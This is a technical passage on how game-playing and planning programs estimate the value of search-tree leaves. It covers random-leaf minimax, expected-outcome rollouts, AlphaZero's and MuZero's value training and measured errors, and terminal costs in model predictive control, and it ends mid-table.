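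In their example of a three-ply search, move a gives Black 2 replies and then White 3 moves, while move b gives Black 3 replies and then White 2 moves. Both lead to six leaves, but a dominates b. With only two possible leaf scores (α = 2), a has the top score with probability 0.90 and b with probability 0.56, counting ties for both. When there are so many possible scores that ties almost never happen, White plays a about 75% of the time.

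The theorem doesn't apply when neither move dominates. For example, if b leaves Black only one reply, b restricts Black more but a gives White more freedom. Move a is then slightly more likely to have the top score when α = 2, but b is more likely to have it for every larger α. Levene and Fenner left open how to measure mobility in such cases. They conjectured that for large α it depends on the product of White's numbers of choices divided by the product of Black's.

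Domination explains how a search of one fixed depth chooses. Showing that a deeper search plays better took a much stronger assumption, which has two parts:

- Every move is either good or bad.
- In the added levels of the tree, White has far more choice after good moves than after bad ones, and Black has far more choice after bad moves than after good ones.

If this holds and α is large enough, a random-leaf search at least two plies deeper than its opponent wins more than half of the decisive games. Whether one extra ply is enough remained an open problem.

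Much of the conclusion is built into the assumption that good moves are tied to mobility. The proof shows that minimax with random leaves picks out mobile positions, but not that those positions win. For evidence that mobility is linked to winning, Levene and Fenner rely on studies such as Hartmann's, which summarised individual moves and did not test the effect of keeping a mobility advantage over several consecutive moves. Levene and Fenner could only conjecture that a lasting advantage is strongly linked to winning.

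The analysis also shows that random leaves are useless if every position has the same number of legal moves. All first moves are then equally likely at any depth, so the program plays at random. Early theories of minimax used such uniform trees. In *The Nature of Minimax Search*, Beal (1999) recalls that several of these theories, including his own, predicted that searching would make an evaluation less reliable, although programs plainly benefited from it. He resolved the conflict with a model in which positions reached from the same parent tend to have the same true value, as they do in real games. Levene and Fenner suspected that the uniform number of moves also contributed to the wrong predictions.

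### Random play to the end of the game

Bruce Abramson used randomness in a different place. Abramson and Korf (1987), in *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, proposed that the value of a position should be its expected outcome, the average result if both sides play random legal moves until the game ends:

expected outcome = sum over all final positions of (probability of reaching it by random play) × (its result)

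When both sides play random legal moves, the probability of reaching a final position by a given sequence of moves is 1 divided by the product of the number of legal moves at each turn. A program can estimate the sum of game results weighted by these probabilities with random rollouts, as Monte Carlo tree search later did, so it needs the rules but no critic.

Abramson and Korf admitted that random play seems unrealistic. They argued that it is the only practical assumption because a program has no information about what lies beyond its leaves. They also relied on the common belief that a strong position helps whoever holds it, even a player who moves at random.

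They tested the idea on small games, where a computer could calculate every expected outcome exactly. In tic-tac-toe, choosing the move with the best expected outcome led to about a sixth as many errors as using a standard evaluation. In a small version of Othello, a game of capturing discs by surrounding them in a line, it led to about a third as many.

In full-size Othello, a program that estimated the values from random samples played 50 games against one that used an evaluation designed by an expert. Both programs looked only one move ahead, and the sampling program won 48–2. But it sometimes needed an hour for a move, while its opponent never took more than two seconds, so the result supports the quality of the estimates but not their efficiency.

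To save time, Abramson and Korf fitted the weights of an ordinary Othello evaluation to the sampled outcomes. In searches of up to three plies, programs using the fitted weights played about as well as those using the experts' weights, and versions with random weights lost heavily to both. The fitted function is a simple outcome-trained critic, except that the outcomes came from random players. *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games* (Abramson, 1987) applied the same procedure to chess, again with good results in tournaments between related evaluations.

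Assuming random play can still make a losing move look good. Suppose a white move allows Black 30 replies, one of which is checkmate while the other 29 lose by force quickly. Random play picks the checkmate in one game out of 30 on average, so the expected outcome is about +0.93, close to the +1 of a certain win. A competent opponent would play the mate at once. A two-ply search with zero leaves would find the mate and give the move −1, even though its value horizon is only two plies and the random games run to the end.

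Unlike the result of a random game, a random score doesn't depend on the position at the leaf or on anything that could follow it. All the useful information in a random-leaf search comes from the number of moves at each level of the tree, which works as a crude value estimate. To see how a chess program plays without this estimate, an experimenter has to give every leaf the same value, because replacing the critic's output with noise leaves a preference for mobility in place.

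## AlphaZero: a value network trained on finished games

Abramson and Korf fitted their Othello evaluation to the results of random games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, also learns its leaf values from the results of complete games, but it plays those games against itself and gets stronger as it trains. Its leaf values therefore come to predict how games between strong players end.

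### The training loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program only the rules of each game and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network returns two outputs. The policy p gives a probability for each legal move, and the value v, between −1 and 1, estimates the result for the player to move. Training repeats the following steps:

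1. From the current position, the program makes 800 passes of Monte Carlo tree search.
2. At the end of each pass, the network supplies v for the new leaf. The program reverses the sign of v at each ply on the way back up, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.
3. The program chooses a move with a probability proportional to the number of passes that tried it, then searches again for the other side.
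4. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program attaches z to every position of the game, from the viewpoint of the player to move there.
5. The network trains on the stored positions, and the next games use the updated network.

During a pass, the program picks the move with the highest total of

Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability under the policy, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n is the number of those passes that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as n grows, so the choice depends increasingly on Q.

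The network's weights change to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large weights

where π is the share of search passes that each move received. The middle term pulls the policy towards the moves that search preferred. The first term pulls v towards z, and for positions that the network can't tell apart, the best v is their average result. Suppose ten such positions led to five wins, three draws and two losses. The average is 0.3. At v = 0.3, the five wins pull upward by 0.7 each, the draws pull downward by 0.3 each and the losses by 1.3 each, and these pulls cancel exactly.

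In chess, Silver and colleagues generated 44 million games in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised processors. The trained program played 100 games against the 2016 champion version of Stockfish, which still had its hand-written evaluation. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72, although it searched about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

### A value horizon as long as the game

If White wins a game of 99 plies, the 50 positions with White to move get the label 1 and the 49 with Black to move get −1. The opening position gets the same label as the position just before checkmate. All the reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, so the return from any position is z, and v estimates its average.

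Whether the search stops after one ply or thirty, it therefore compares estimates of the final result. A mistake that is sure to lose in sixty moves counts as much as one that is sure to lose in five, provided v reflects both. (AlphaZero's successor MuZero gave up this simple target in video games, where it discounts rewards and builds targets partly on its own estimates.)

The training procedure makes two small exceptions to using finished games. Chess games that go on too long count as draws, even if one side would have won after the cut-off. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, report a limit of 512 plies for the training run they studied. In that run, the program could also resign in 80% of games once its expected score fell to 5% or less, and it played the other 20% to the end. The label of a resigned game comes from the network's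 own estimate that the game is lost.

### Limits of the training target

Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, define v as the expected outcome under the program's current policy. This can differ from the result of perfect play because z comes from self-play. Suppose Black can draw an endgame only by finding a difficult series of moves, and the program finds them in 60% of its games and loses the rest. With perfect play the position is worth 0, but v for Black settles near −0.4. If the program later learns to find the moves every time, v for the same position rises to 0.

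The players in training are also weaker than the finished program. They make 800 passes per move and add random noise to their choices so that the games vary. In the match against Stockfish, AlphaZero had a minute per move, enough to search nearly five million positions.

A second limit is that v is the same for a quick win and a slow one if both are certain, since the target is 1 for both. In practice v may be a little lower for the slow win, because the players sometimes spoil it or reach the maximum game length.

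Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran into this problem with chess networks that learned winning chances from Stockfish and played without search. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, and in one game a network passed up a mate in three for a mate in five. Because the network had no memory of its earlier moves, it could switch between winning plans, and it sometimes failed to win at all. As a remedy, the researchers let Stockfish choose when the top five moves all scored above 99%. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, instead added a slight discount to favour quicker wins, but could not establish that it helped.

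The third limit is the number of finished games. AlphaZero's chess training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion examples, but only 44 million games, so each result served as a label about 65 times on average. Consecutive positions are similar and share one label, so a hundred positions from one game hold far less information about v than one position from each of a hundred games. For this reason, the run that McGrath and colleagues studied sampled at most 30 positions per game on average.

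Trudeau and Bowling addressed the shortage by starting many training games from stored positions in the middle of earlier games. These games are shorter, so the same number of moves produces more results. Their program learned faster than standard AlphaZero in Connect Four and in Go on a 9×9 board. Training on a wider variety of positions, including ones it would otherwise have rarely reached, probably helped too.

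### Playing from the value network alone

The most direct way to measure how much v contributes is to test a program that searches no further than its own next move. Ruoss and colleagues had AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero each evaluate the position after every legal move and play the move with the best value. They compared these with versions that used only the policy and versions that ran a full search of 400 passes. The ratings come from a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. The puzzle score is the share of 10,000 chess puzzles in which the program found every move of the solution.

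| Version | AlphaZero rating | AlphaZero puzzles | Leela rating | Leela puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 1777 | 56.1% | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Value only, one move ahead | 1992 | 82.0% | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Full search, 400 passes | 2470 | 95.6% | 2858 | 99.6% |

If every leaf value is zero, a program that looks one move ahead can find a checkmate in one but otherwise plays at random. With AlphaZero's value network, the same search solved 82% of the puzzles, so nearly all the knowledge of what happens after the first move must have come from the network.

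Search still adds a lot, raising AlphaZero's rating by 478 points and Leela's by 440. With gaps that large, the stronger player would expect to score about 93 or 94% of the available game points. Greater depth doesn't account for all of the gain, because the full search also uses the policy to decide which moves to examine. But a better network can make up for most of the missing search. Leela's value network, looking one move ahead, came within 52 rating points of AlphaZero with 400 passes and solved slightly more puzzles.

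### Measured errors in the value estimates

When a computer can solve a game, researchers can compare v with the true value of each position. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and checked every legal position. The program soon played the game perfectly, yet some of its values were badly wrong. They measured squared error, which reaches its maximum of 4 when the network is certain of a win in a lost position or the reverse. Their figures imply that roughly 4% of positions had an error above 3.

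Errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training. When the experimenters started training games from random legal positions instead, these very large errors disappeared. The network could therefore learn the right values, and the errors were due to the selection of positions it was trained on.

In some positions the policy chose the winning move while v predicted defeat. The loss function allows this because it trains the two outputs separately, with no term that makes them agree.

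Grupen and colleagues searched for bad estimates in Connect Four and a 4×4 version of tic-tac-toe. They had the program play 100,000 games against itself, choosing the move its search rated lowest, and collected endgame positions where v had a squared error above 1. An error that large is possible only when the position is won or lost and v has the wrong sign. They found more than 50,000 such positions in Connect Four, with an average error of 2.36, and more than 10,000 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe, with an average of 2.63. Because these positions were selected for their large errors, the averages don't measure how often v fails in ordinary play. A modified training method, which added mirrored and rotated positions and sometimes chose moves by value alone, reduced the average errors on these positions by 45% and 55%, respectively.

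*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* measures AlphaZero's errors against exact solutions for Connect Four and Hex on a 7×7 board. A network trained on the best value found one move ahead had more accurate values than AlphaZero's network. Part of the difference may come from the training target, since AlphaZero's network learns the average result of imperfect, deliberately varied play, while the solver assumes perfect play.

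An error in v doesn't always lead to a bad move. If every value were too high by the same amount, the program would still rank the moves correctly and play perfectly. The experimenters therefore also measured how much worse each chosen move was than the best one available. The more accurate network, looking only one move ahead, remained competitive with AlphaZero's full search while using much less computation. Othello and 9×9 Go are too large for exact checks, but in both games an existing AlphaZero-style program became stronger when it used this network's values instead of its own, with the same number of search passes.

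### What probing found in the network

McGrath and colleagues examined what AlphaZero's chess network represents. Using up to 100,000 positions from human games, they tried to predict familiar chess concepts from the network's internal activity with linear formulas. Some concepts, such as king safety, mobility and threats, came from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. Others were more specific, such as whether a player has both bishops.

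The formulas could reconstruct many of the concepts from the network's activations, often more accurately than from the raw board description that the network receives. AlphaZero had not trained on human games, so it had computed this information for itself. The reconstructions were incomplete, and a successful one shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

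The researchers also tried to predict v from sets of these concepts at different stages of training. Early on, v mostly followed material, the piece count that dominated Shannon's formula. King safety and mobility became important only later. The training target was the final result throughout, so the value horizon was already the whole game when v was little more than a piece count, and further training improved the forecast without lengthening the horizon.

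### Self-play chess on a small budget

Training of this kind no longer needs thousands of processors. Braun trained a chess program from random weights in two and a half days on one computer with eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. That figure leaves out the experiments that led to the final design. The network has 6.3 million parameters and learned from 3.25 million games, about a fourteenth as many as AlphaZero used. Matches against Stockfish 13, held to fixed amounts of search, gave the following ratings:

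| Search passes per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None, policy only | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The gain from each tenfold increase shrinks, from 469 points to 189 and then 137.

Braun also describes a failure that shows how much training depends on the label at the end of the game. An earlier version left the late part of very long games out of its training data and searched those positions less. The network then learned little about converting an advantage into checkmate, and at the worst stage 27–32% of games reached the length limit. Those games had no result, so the program used the value from a shallow search as the label for the whole game. More than a third of new training positions received such a label. The poor labels made the network worse at finishing games, which produced more unfinished games.

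The final version searches long endings fully and makes a dedicated full search at the cut-off. In a test on positions where play continued past the cut-off, this search predicted the eventual result with an average squared error of 0.193, compared with 0.388 for a count of material. The program regained its ability to finish games, but Braun had changed several other settings at the same time and could not say which change was responsible.

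### The dispute over what AlphaZero optimises

AI researchers disagree about whether a system like AlphaZero pursues the true result of the game or whatever its learned evaluator scores highly.

Those who say AlphaZero pursues the game's result point to its search. Monte Carlo tree search keeps returning to every move, so with unlimited time it would explore the complete game tree and score every line by the rules, and errors in v would no longer affect its choice of move. On this view, the network is a store of precomputed search results that saves time without changing the goal. Supporters also note that Go programs of this family give up territory to make a win safer when ahead and take large risks when behind, which a program that valued territory for its own sake would not do.

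The opposing view is that training a system on a signal doesn't make it pursue that signal. Training produces an evaluator, and the search finds moves that the evaluator rates highly. The evaluator might track winning, or something that coincided with winning in past games, such as capturing pieces. It would be right to say that AlphaZero pursues winning if it chose moves mainly by searching to the end of the game, but it relies mostly on the evaluator.

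The second view correctly describes how the program chooses a move after any finite amount of search, except where the search reaches the end of the game. The argument from unlimited search is sound, but no program can carry out such a search. With about 30 legal moves per position, a complete tree of ten plies has some 6 × 10¹⁴ positions, which AlphaZero would need more than 200 years to evaluate. In the middle of a game, nearly every number that the search averages is therefore an output of the network.

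The two views predict the same move wherever v is accurate, and training on z tends to make v more accurate. They can predict different moves in a case like the chess fortress, where the side with less material has an unbreakable defence. Suppose v gives White 0.8 in such a position, because self-play has rarely reached one, and 0.6 in another position where White does have good winning chances. White heads for the fortress. The true result is a draw, but to find this the search would have to follow the play for up to a hundred plies, until the fifty-move rule ends the game. If self-play then produces enough of these draws, training on the label z = 0 lowers v and the program stops making the mistake.

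Before that, how much search corrects the network's errors depends on whether they are independent. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging over many leaves tends to cancel the errors, whereas minimax can carry the largest one to the top of the tree. If 100 leaves have independent errors of about 0.3, their average is off by about 0.03. But in the fortress, every leaf value is too high for the same reason, so the average is as wrong as a single estimate.

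Experiments show both effects. In tic-tac-toe, Grupen and colleagues found that search completely concealed the network's errors, and the program played perfectly. In chess, Braun trained a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The smaller one trailed by 176 rating points when both made 25 passes per move and by 258 when both made 250. If search were cancelling out the errors, the gap should have narrowed. In a later comparison, a small network reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 passes, while the full network reached 3,114 with 10,000. The small networks also had weaker policies, so errors in their values may not explain the whole gap.

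In 2022, Tony Wang and others attacked a professional-level Go program of AlphaZero's type and beat it with simple moves that an amateur could easily answer. Grupen and colleagues, who cite the attack, suspect that poor value estimates in rarely visited positions contributed to the defeats, but they did not test this in Go.

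## MuZero: value targets that build on earlier estimates

AlphaZero learns its leaf values from finished games. That works well when a game lasts a few hundred moves and only the result counts, but an Atari game can last half an hour and award points throughout. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, plays both kinds of game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero keeps AlphaZero's tree search but uses a learned model of the game instead of the rules, and in Atari games it trains its value network on a target that is itself partly an estimate.

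### A model trained over five steps

MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns recent observations, such as the last 32 Atari screens, into a hidden state, a large array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third returns a policy and a value for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. The search grows its tree by applying the second part repeatedly and gets its leaf values from the third.

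During training, the program picks a moment from a stored game and feeds the next five actions through the model. At each step, it trains the predicted policy to match the search's choice of moves, the predicted reward to match the observed reward, and the predicted value to match a value target. The hidden states only need to support these predictions, so they don't have to resemble the screen.

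The five steps don't limit the search, which can apply the model any number of times. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) report an average tree depth of about 15, both for 50 search passes in Pong and for 400 in Go. They also trained a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. In three Atari games, the pictures followed the real game for about five steps and then drifted from it. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), they stayed close for much longer.

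MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game because its model has no rule for ending one. In Gomoku, the tree can contain moves made after one side has won. Guei and colleagues found that the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end, so these moves did little harm.

### Ten observed rewards and an estimate

The value target for the state at step t is

z = u₁ + γ u₂ + … + γ^(n−1) u_n + γ^n ν

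Here u₁ to u_n are the next n rewards that the program actually collected, and ν is the value that the tree search computed when the program reached step t + n. The settings differ between the two kinds of game:

| | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.997 |
| Observed rewards in the target | All, to the end of the game | The next 10 |
| Later estimate in the target | None | Search value 10 steps later |
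| Search passes per decision | 800 | 50 |

In chess, shogi and Go, the only reward is the final result, so the target is the same as AlphaZero's. In Atari, most of the target usually comes from the estimate, which is the search value after ten steps. Suppose the program earns 10 points at the third step and 10 at the eighth, and the search value is 400. The rewards contribute about 20 to the target, and the discounted search value contributes 388.

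A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, gets more training out of each game by searching old positions again with the latest network. It uses n = 5, and its later estimate comes from a recent copy of the value network instead of a search.

Scores vary enormously between Atari games, so MuZero's network predicts values on a compressed scale, close to a square root, and the program converts each prediction back before using it. The results are not quite average returns, because averaging on a compressed scale favours safe states. If a state leads to 0 or 10,000 points with equal probability, and the network can't predict which, the converted value is about 2,780 instead of 5,000.

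### Why ten steps is not the horizon

Ten-step targets don't limit the network to looking ten steps ahead, because they are a form of bootstrapping. The network learned the value at step t + 10 from the ten rewards after that and a still later estimate, and so on to the end of the game. Substituting each target into the one before gives

z = (10 rewards) + γ¹⁰ × [ (next 10 rewards) + γ¹⁰ × [ … ] ]

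A reward that arrives k steps later therefore ends up with weight γ^(k−1), whatever n is. Only the discount reduces it.

As in the option B example, n affects only how quickly information about a reward travels back to earlier states. If each round of training fits every target exactly, the information moves back n steps per round. It reaches a state 333 steps before the reward after 34 rounds with n = 10, and after 333 rounds with n = 1. Either way, the value of that state settles at 0.37 times the reward. MuZero's training doesn't proceed in such exact rounds, but the search helps information travel back faster because ν already includes leaf values from beyond step t + n. The Atari training also ran for a million batches, which leaves plenty of time for information to travel.

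### A time scale of 22 seconds

With γ = 0.997, the time scale 1/(1 − γ) is about 333 decisions. The program makes one decision every four frames, and an Atari console shows 60 frames per second, so 333 decisions take about 22 seconds. Schrittwieser and colleagues allowed games of up to 108,000 frames, which is 30 minutes or 27,000 decisions.

Rewards don't stop counting after 22 seconds, but they fade quickly:

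| Delay of the reward | Decisions | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 | 0.96 |
| 22 seconds | 333 | 0.37 |
| 1 minute | 900 | 0.07 |
| 2 minutes | 1,800 | 0.004 |
| 5 minutes | 4,500 | 0.000001 |

A bonus of 1,000 points a minute from now is worth about as much as 67 points now. A bonus of a million points five minutes from now would be worth little more than one point now, which is far smaller than the network's ordinary errors.

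The search accounts for only a small part of this reach. A tree 15 decisions deep covers one second of play. If rewards arrive evenly, that second holds about 4% of the total weight, and the other 96% comes from the leaf values.

A time scale of 22 seconds was enough for most Atari games. In the median game of 57, MuZero beat random play by about 20 times as much as human testers did. Many points follow soon after the actions that earn them. A program that avoids losing a life in the next few seconds also protects its later score, even if that score has almost no weight in its values.

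Skiing is an exception. The penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run. MuZero scored −29,968, compared with −17,098 for random play and −4,337 for a human. R2D2, an earlier program that used the same discount but no search, did just as badly. A short time scale would explain both scores, but Schrittwieser and colleagues did not test this by changing the discount. MuZero also scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, but there a program may never find the first reward, and a longer horizon can't help a critic that has no rewards to learn from.

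### Errors also travel back

Each estimate in the chain passes its errors on to the estimates built from it. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) works out how these errors add up when the target contains a single reward. The one-step error at a state is the difference between the state's estimated value and its target, which is the reward plus the next state's estimated value. On a fixed path without discounting, the total error in a state's value equals the sum of the one-step errors from that state to the end of the path.

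If the one-step errors are independent and typically 0.1 in size, their sum over 1,000 steps is typically about 0.1 × √1000 = 3.2. If they all have the same sign, the sum is 100. The training loss measures only the one-step errors, so it can be low even when the values of early states are badly wrong. A discount factor below 1 limits the accumulation to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. MuZero's discount shortens the value horizon, but it also keeps errors from building up over a whole game.

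A larger n helps too, since it leaves fewer estimates in the chain. The drawback is that the observed rewards reflect the actions in the recording, and some of those may be worse than what the program would do now. Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate formula for the squared error at the start of a task of H steps:

error² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

L is the training loss, and A is the average amount by which the recorded actions fall short of the policy the critic should evaluate. The first term shrinks and the second grows as n increases.

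Experiments on a simple task called a combination lock show both effects. The right action moves one step along a chain, and a wrong action leads back to the start. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, from 2025, compares one-step and 64-step targets on chains of 256 to 4,096 steps. It reports that errors accumulated with one-step targets and that no adjustment of the training settings fixed this. Xu and colleagues found that the one-step error grew about a thousandfold between chains of 512 and 4,096 steps. The 64-step targets avoided this on clean recordings, but they failed when the recordings contained any wrong actions, even 1 in 500.

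Xu and colleagues' method chooses the length of each target separately. It extends a target through a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. On six groups of simulated robot tasks lasting 500 to 4,000 steps, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 49% for fixed eight-step targets. Yet 77% of its targets contained just one observed reward, and none contained more than six. These agents choose actions by comparing critic scores and don't simulate the future, so the result concerns critics rather than planners. It is still good evidence that a critic trained on very short targets can learn about consequences thousands of steps away.

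Xu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9999 for a second set of tasks, which lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps. That discount factor gives a time scale of 10,000 steps, about 30 times as long as MuZero's.

### How much the depth of the search mattered

If the leaf values account for most of the later consequences, a program should be able to do well with a shallow search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested MuZero on eight tasks. Three were video games (Ms. Pacman, Hero and a simplified maze game, Minipacman). Two were strategy games, Go on a 9×9 board and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The other three were control tasks, which involved swinging a two-part pendulum upright (Acrobot), making a simulated cheetah run and making a simulated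 human stand up.

They first compared versions that used the search for different purposes. On their scale, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full program.

| Version | Median score over the eight tasks |
|---|---|
| One-step planning, for training targets only | 46.7% |
| Full search to choose actions in training, one-step targets | 66.7% |
| Full search for training targets only | 68.5% |
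| Full search for both in training, none in the final test | 90.3% |
| Full search throughout | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, by producing better targets and more useful experience. By the end of training, the policy network had learned much of what the search could find. Schrittwieser and colleagues had noticed something similar in Atari, where MuZero played well from its policy alone and gained little from more than about 100 search passes.

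Hamrick and colleagues then trained with the tree depth limited to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or unlimited, while keeping the number of passes the same. At the depth limit, the search stopped and used the value network's estimate. They tested the trained policy networks without search. The table below combines these results with the settings for each task. The scores without search come from the version trained with unlimited depth.

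| Task | Time scale in decisions | Observed rewards per target | Score without search in the test | Effect of deeper trees in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 200 | 10 | 92.5% | Better |
| Hero | 200 | 10 | 100.3% | None detected |
| Minipacman | 33 | 10 | 96.8% | Worse |
| Sokoban | 100 | 10 | 88.1% | Better |
| 9×9 Go | No discounting | Mixed lengths | 55.5% | Better |
| Acrobot | 200 | 50 | 32.6% | Better |
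| Cheetah | 200 | 50 | 94.8% | None detected |
| Humanoid | 200 | 30 | 87.7% | None detected |

The depth made little difference in most tasks, and a depth of 2 was enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go. Depth still mattered in Go, where its rank correlation with the score was 0.96. A correlation of 1 would mean that every increase in depth brought a higher score. Performance also fell the most in Go and Acrobot when the final test allowed no search.

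These results fit the idea that a two-step search can rely on its leaf values for everything beyond those two steps. But Hamrick and colleagues varied only the search and didn't shorten the horizon of the leaf values, so the results can't show how much of the performance depended on that horizon.

More search during play didn't always help either. With 625 passes per decision, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number, possibly because model errors build up in deep trees. Guei and colleagues later found that the effect depends on the game. More passes kept improving play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, which the program had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of passes.

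Guei and colleagues also looked at why an inaccurate model does little harm in smaller searches. In Go, the values along a simulated line were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging them removed much of the error. In Pong, averaging didn't help, but the errors stayed within a narrow range however long the simulation ran.

### Why breadth-first search failed

Hamrick and colleagues also took fully trained programs and replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. This search ignores the policy and passes the highest value it finds up the tree instead of an average. Scores collapsed with any amount of search, even when it used the real game instead of the learned model. This suggests that the value network caused the collapse.

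In Sokoban, the program has five possible actions, so five passes of breadth-first search evaluate the result of each action once, and the program takes the action with the highest value. This one-step search would play perfectly with exact leaf values, but it did much worse than the policy network without search.

Hamrick and colleagues think this happens because the critic makes its largest errors after actions that the policy rarely takes. The program has rarely seen what follows those actions, so it has had few chances to correct its estimates. A search that takes the highest value then tends to pick an overestimate. Suppose there are five actions, and the usual one is worth 0.8, which the critic estimates correctly. The other four are each worth 0.5, but the critic's estimate for each is independently and equally likely to be 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low. There is a 15 in 16 chance that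 at least one of them appears to be worth 0.9, in which case the search chooses a worse action than the usual one.

MuZero's usual search avoids most of these errors because, like AlphaZero's, it gives only a small bonus to actions with a low probability under the policy. After 25 passes, an untried action with a probability of 1% has a bonus of about 0.06 and an average value of 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search won't try it as long as another action has a clearly better rating, so the critic's error doesn't affect the result.

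A value network doesn't always need this protection. In chess, AlphaZero played better when it looked one move ahead using only its value network than when it used only its policy network. The value network had trained on millions of games, which may have included enough weak moves for it to learn what follows them. Hamrick and colleagues left Go out of the breadth-first test, so their results don't show whether value networks for board games are more robust.

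The same problem appears in more recent programs that control simulated robots. *TD-M(PC)²*, from 2025, describes a mismatch between the planner, which chooses the actions in the training data, and the policy that the critic is supposed to evaluate. According to the paper, the critic has to estimate values for actions missing from the data, and bootstrapping then spreads the resulting errors to other states.

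Value estimates can also be too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tests the critic of a program called TD-MPC2 on episodes from a stronger program. When TD-MPC2 had trained without its planner, its critic gave values that were far too low and almost the same for every episode, because its training had not included such good results. Training with a planner that tries many random actions partly corrected this. As a more direct precaution, *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lets the program choose only actions that the search has tried, since one bad move can end a game.

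### Replacing the leaf values with rollouts

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) removed the value network from the search in *What model does MuZero learn?* to find out how much the learned model contributes by itself. They trained 30 programs on Cart Pole, where the program balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. At each leaf, they replaced the network's value with a random rollout inside the learned model. Long rollouts take a lot of computation, so they limited how far ahead the search could plan.

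| Game | Limit in steps | Search without the policy | Search guided by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 16 | Partly successful | Better than the policy alone, with enough passes |
| Lunar Lander | 128 | Failed completely | Better than the policy alone, with enough passes |
| Breakout | 32 | Failed completely | No better than the policy alone |

In Breakout, 32 decisions last about two seconds at four frames per decision. The replacement changes the value horizon from a gradual fade over hundreds of decisions to a sharp stop after 32. But it also assumes random play after the leaf and relies on the learned model for many more steps, so the short horizon may not be what caused the failures. He and colleagues ran the same searches with the real game in place of the learned model. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, these searches did clearly better under the same limits, so errors in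 the model account for a good part of the loss.

Their measurements of the model support this. Its reward predictions were nearly exact over the first few steps and worsened with each further step, even for the program's own usual behaviour. They were worst for sequences of actions that the program was unlikely to take. With such a model, it makes sense to simulate only a few steps and use a value network that learned from real rewards to estimate what follows.

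Robot planners without a far-reaching leaf value show how much a short simulation can do on its own. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) studies planners that compare imagined futures with a target state, on sixteen simulated tasks. Their learned model could guide planning only when the target was close to the end of the imagined trajectory. The experiments included a perfect simulator to separate the effect of the target's distance from the effect of prediction errors. Replanning after each new observation helped a little. Nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration helped most, because they gave the planner targets within its short reach that led towards the distant one.

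## Terminal costs in model predictive control

Engineers were combining short simulations with estimates of later costs long before MuZero. Bertsekas traces the idea to the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s and to early applications in chemical plants, where it got the name model predictive control, or MPC. At each step, an MPC controller finds the N inputs with the lowest predicted cost from the current state x₀, applies the first of them and plans again. The predicted cost is

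ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_(N−1), u_(N−1)) + V_f(x_N)

The stage cost ℓ increases with distance from a target and with the effort of each input u. N is the search depth, which engineers call the prediction horizon, and V_f is the terminal cost. The task is usually to hold something steady, such as a water level, for as long as the plant runs. Future costs are normally not discounted, and the main concern is stability, meaning whether the state settles at the target.

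### An unstable system and a short horizon

Bertsekas explains MPC with systems whose state is a single number. Take one that doubles its distance from the target at every step unless the controller intervenes:

next x = 2x + u, with stage cost x² + 10u²

With N = 1 and no terminal cost, the controller minimises x² + 10u². The input u can't change the present x, and its benefit appears only in the next state, which the sum leaves out. The best input is therefore zero, and x keeps doubling. With a longer horizon, the sum includes some of the benefit. The table shows the factor by which x is multiplied at each step and the value of x after ten steps, starting from x = 1.

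| Controller | Multiplier per step | x after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1, no terminal cost | 2.00 | 1,024 |
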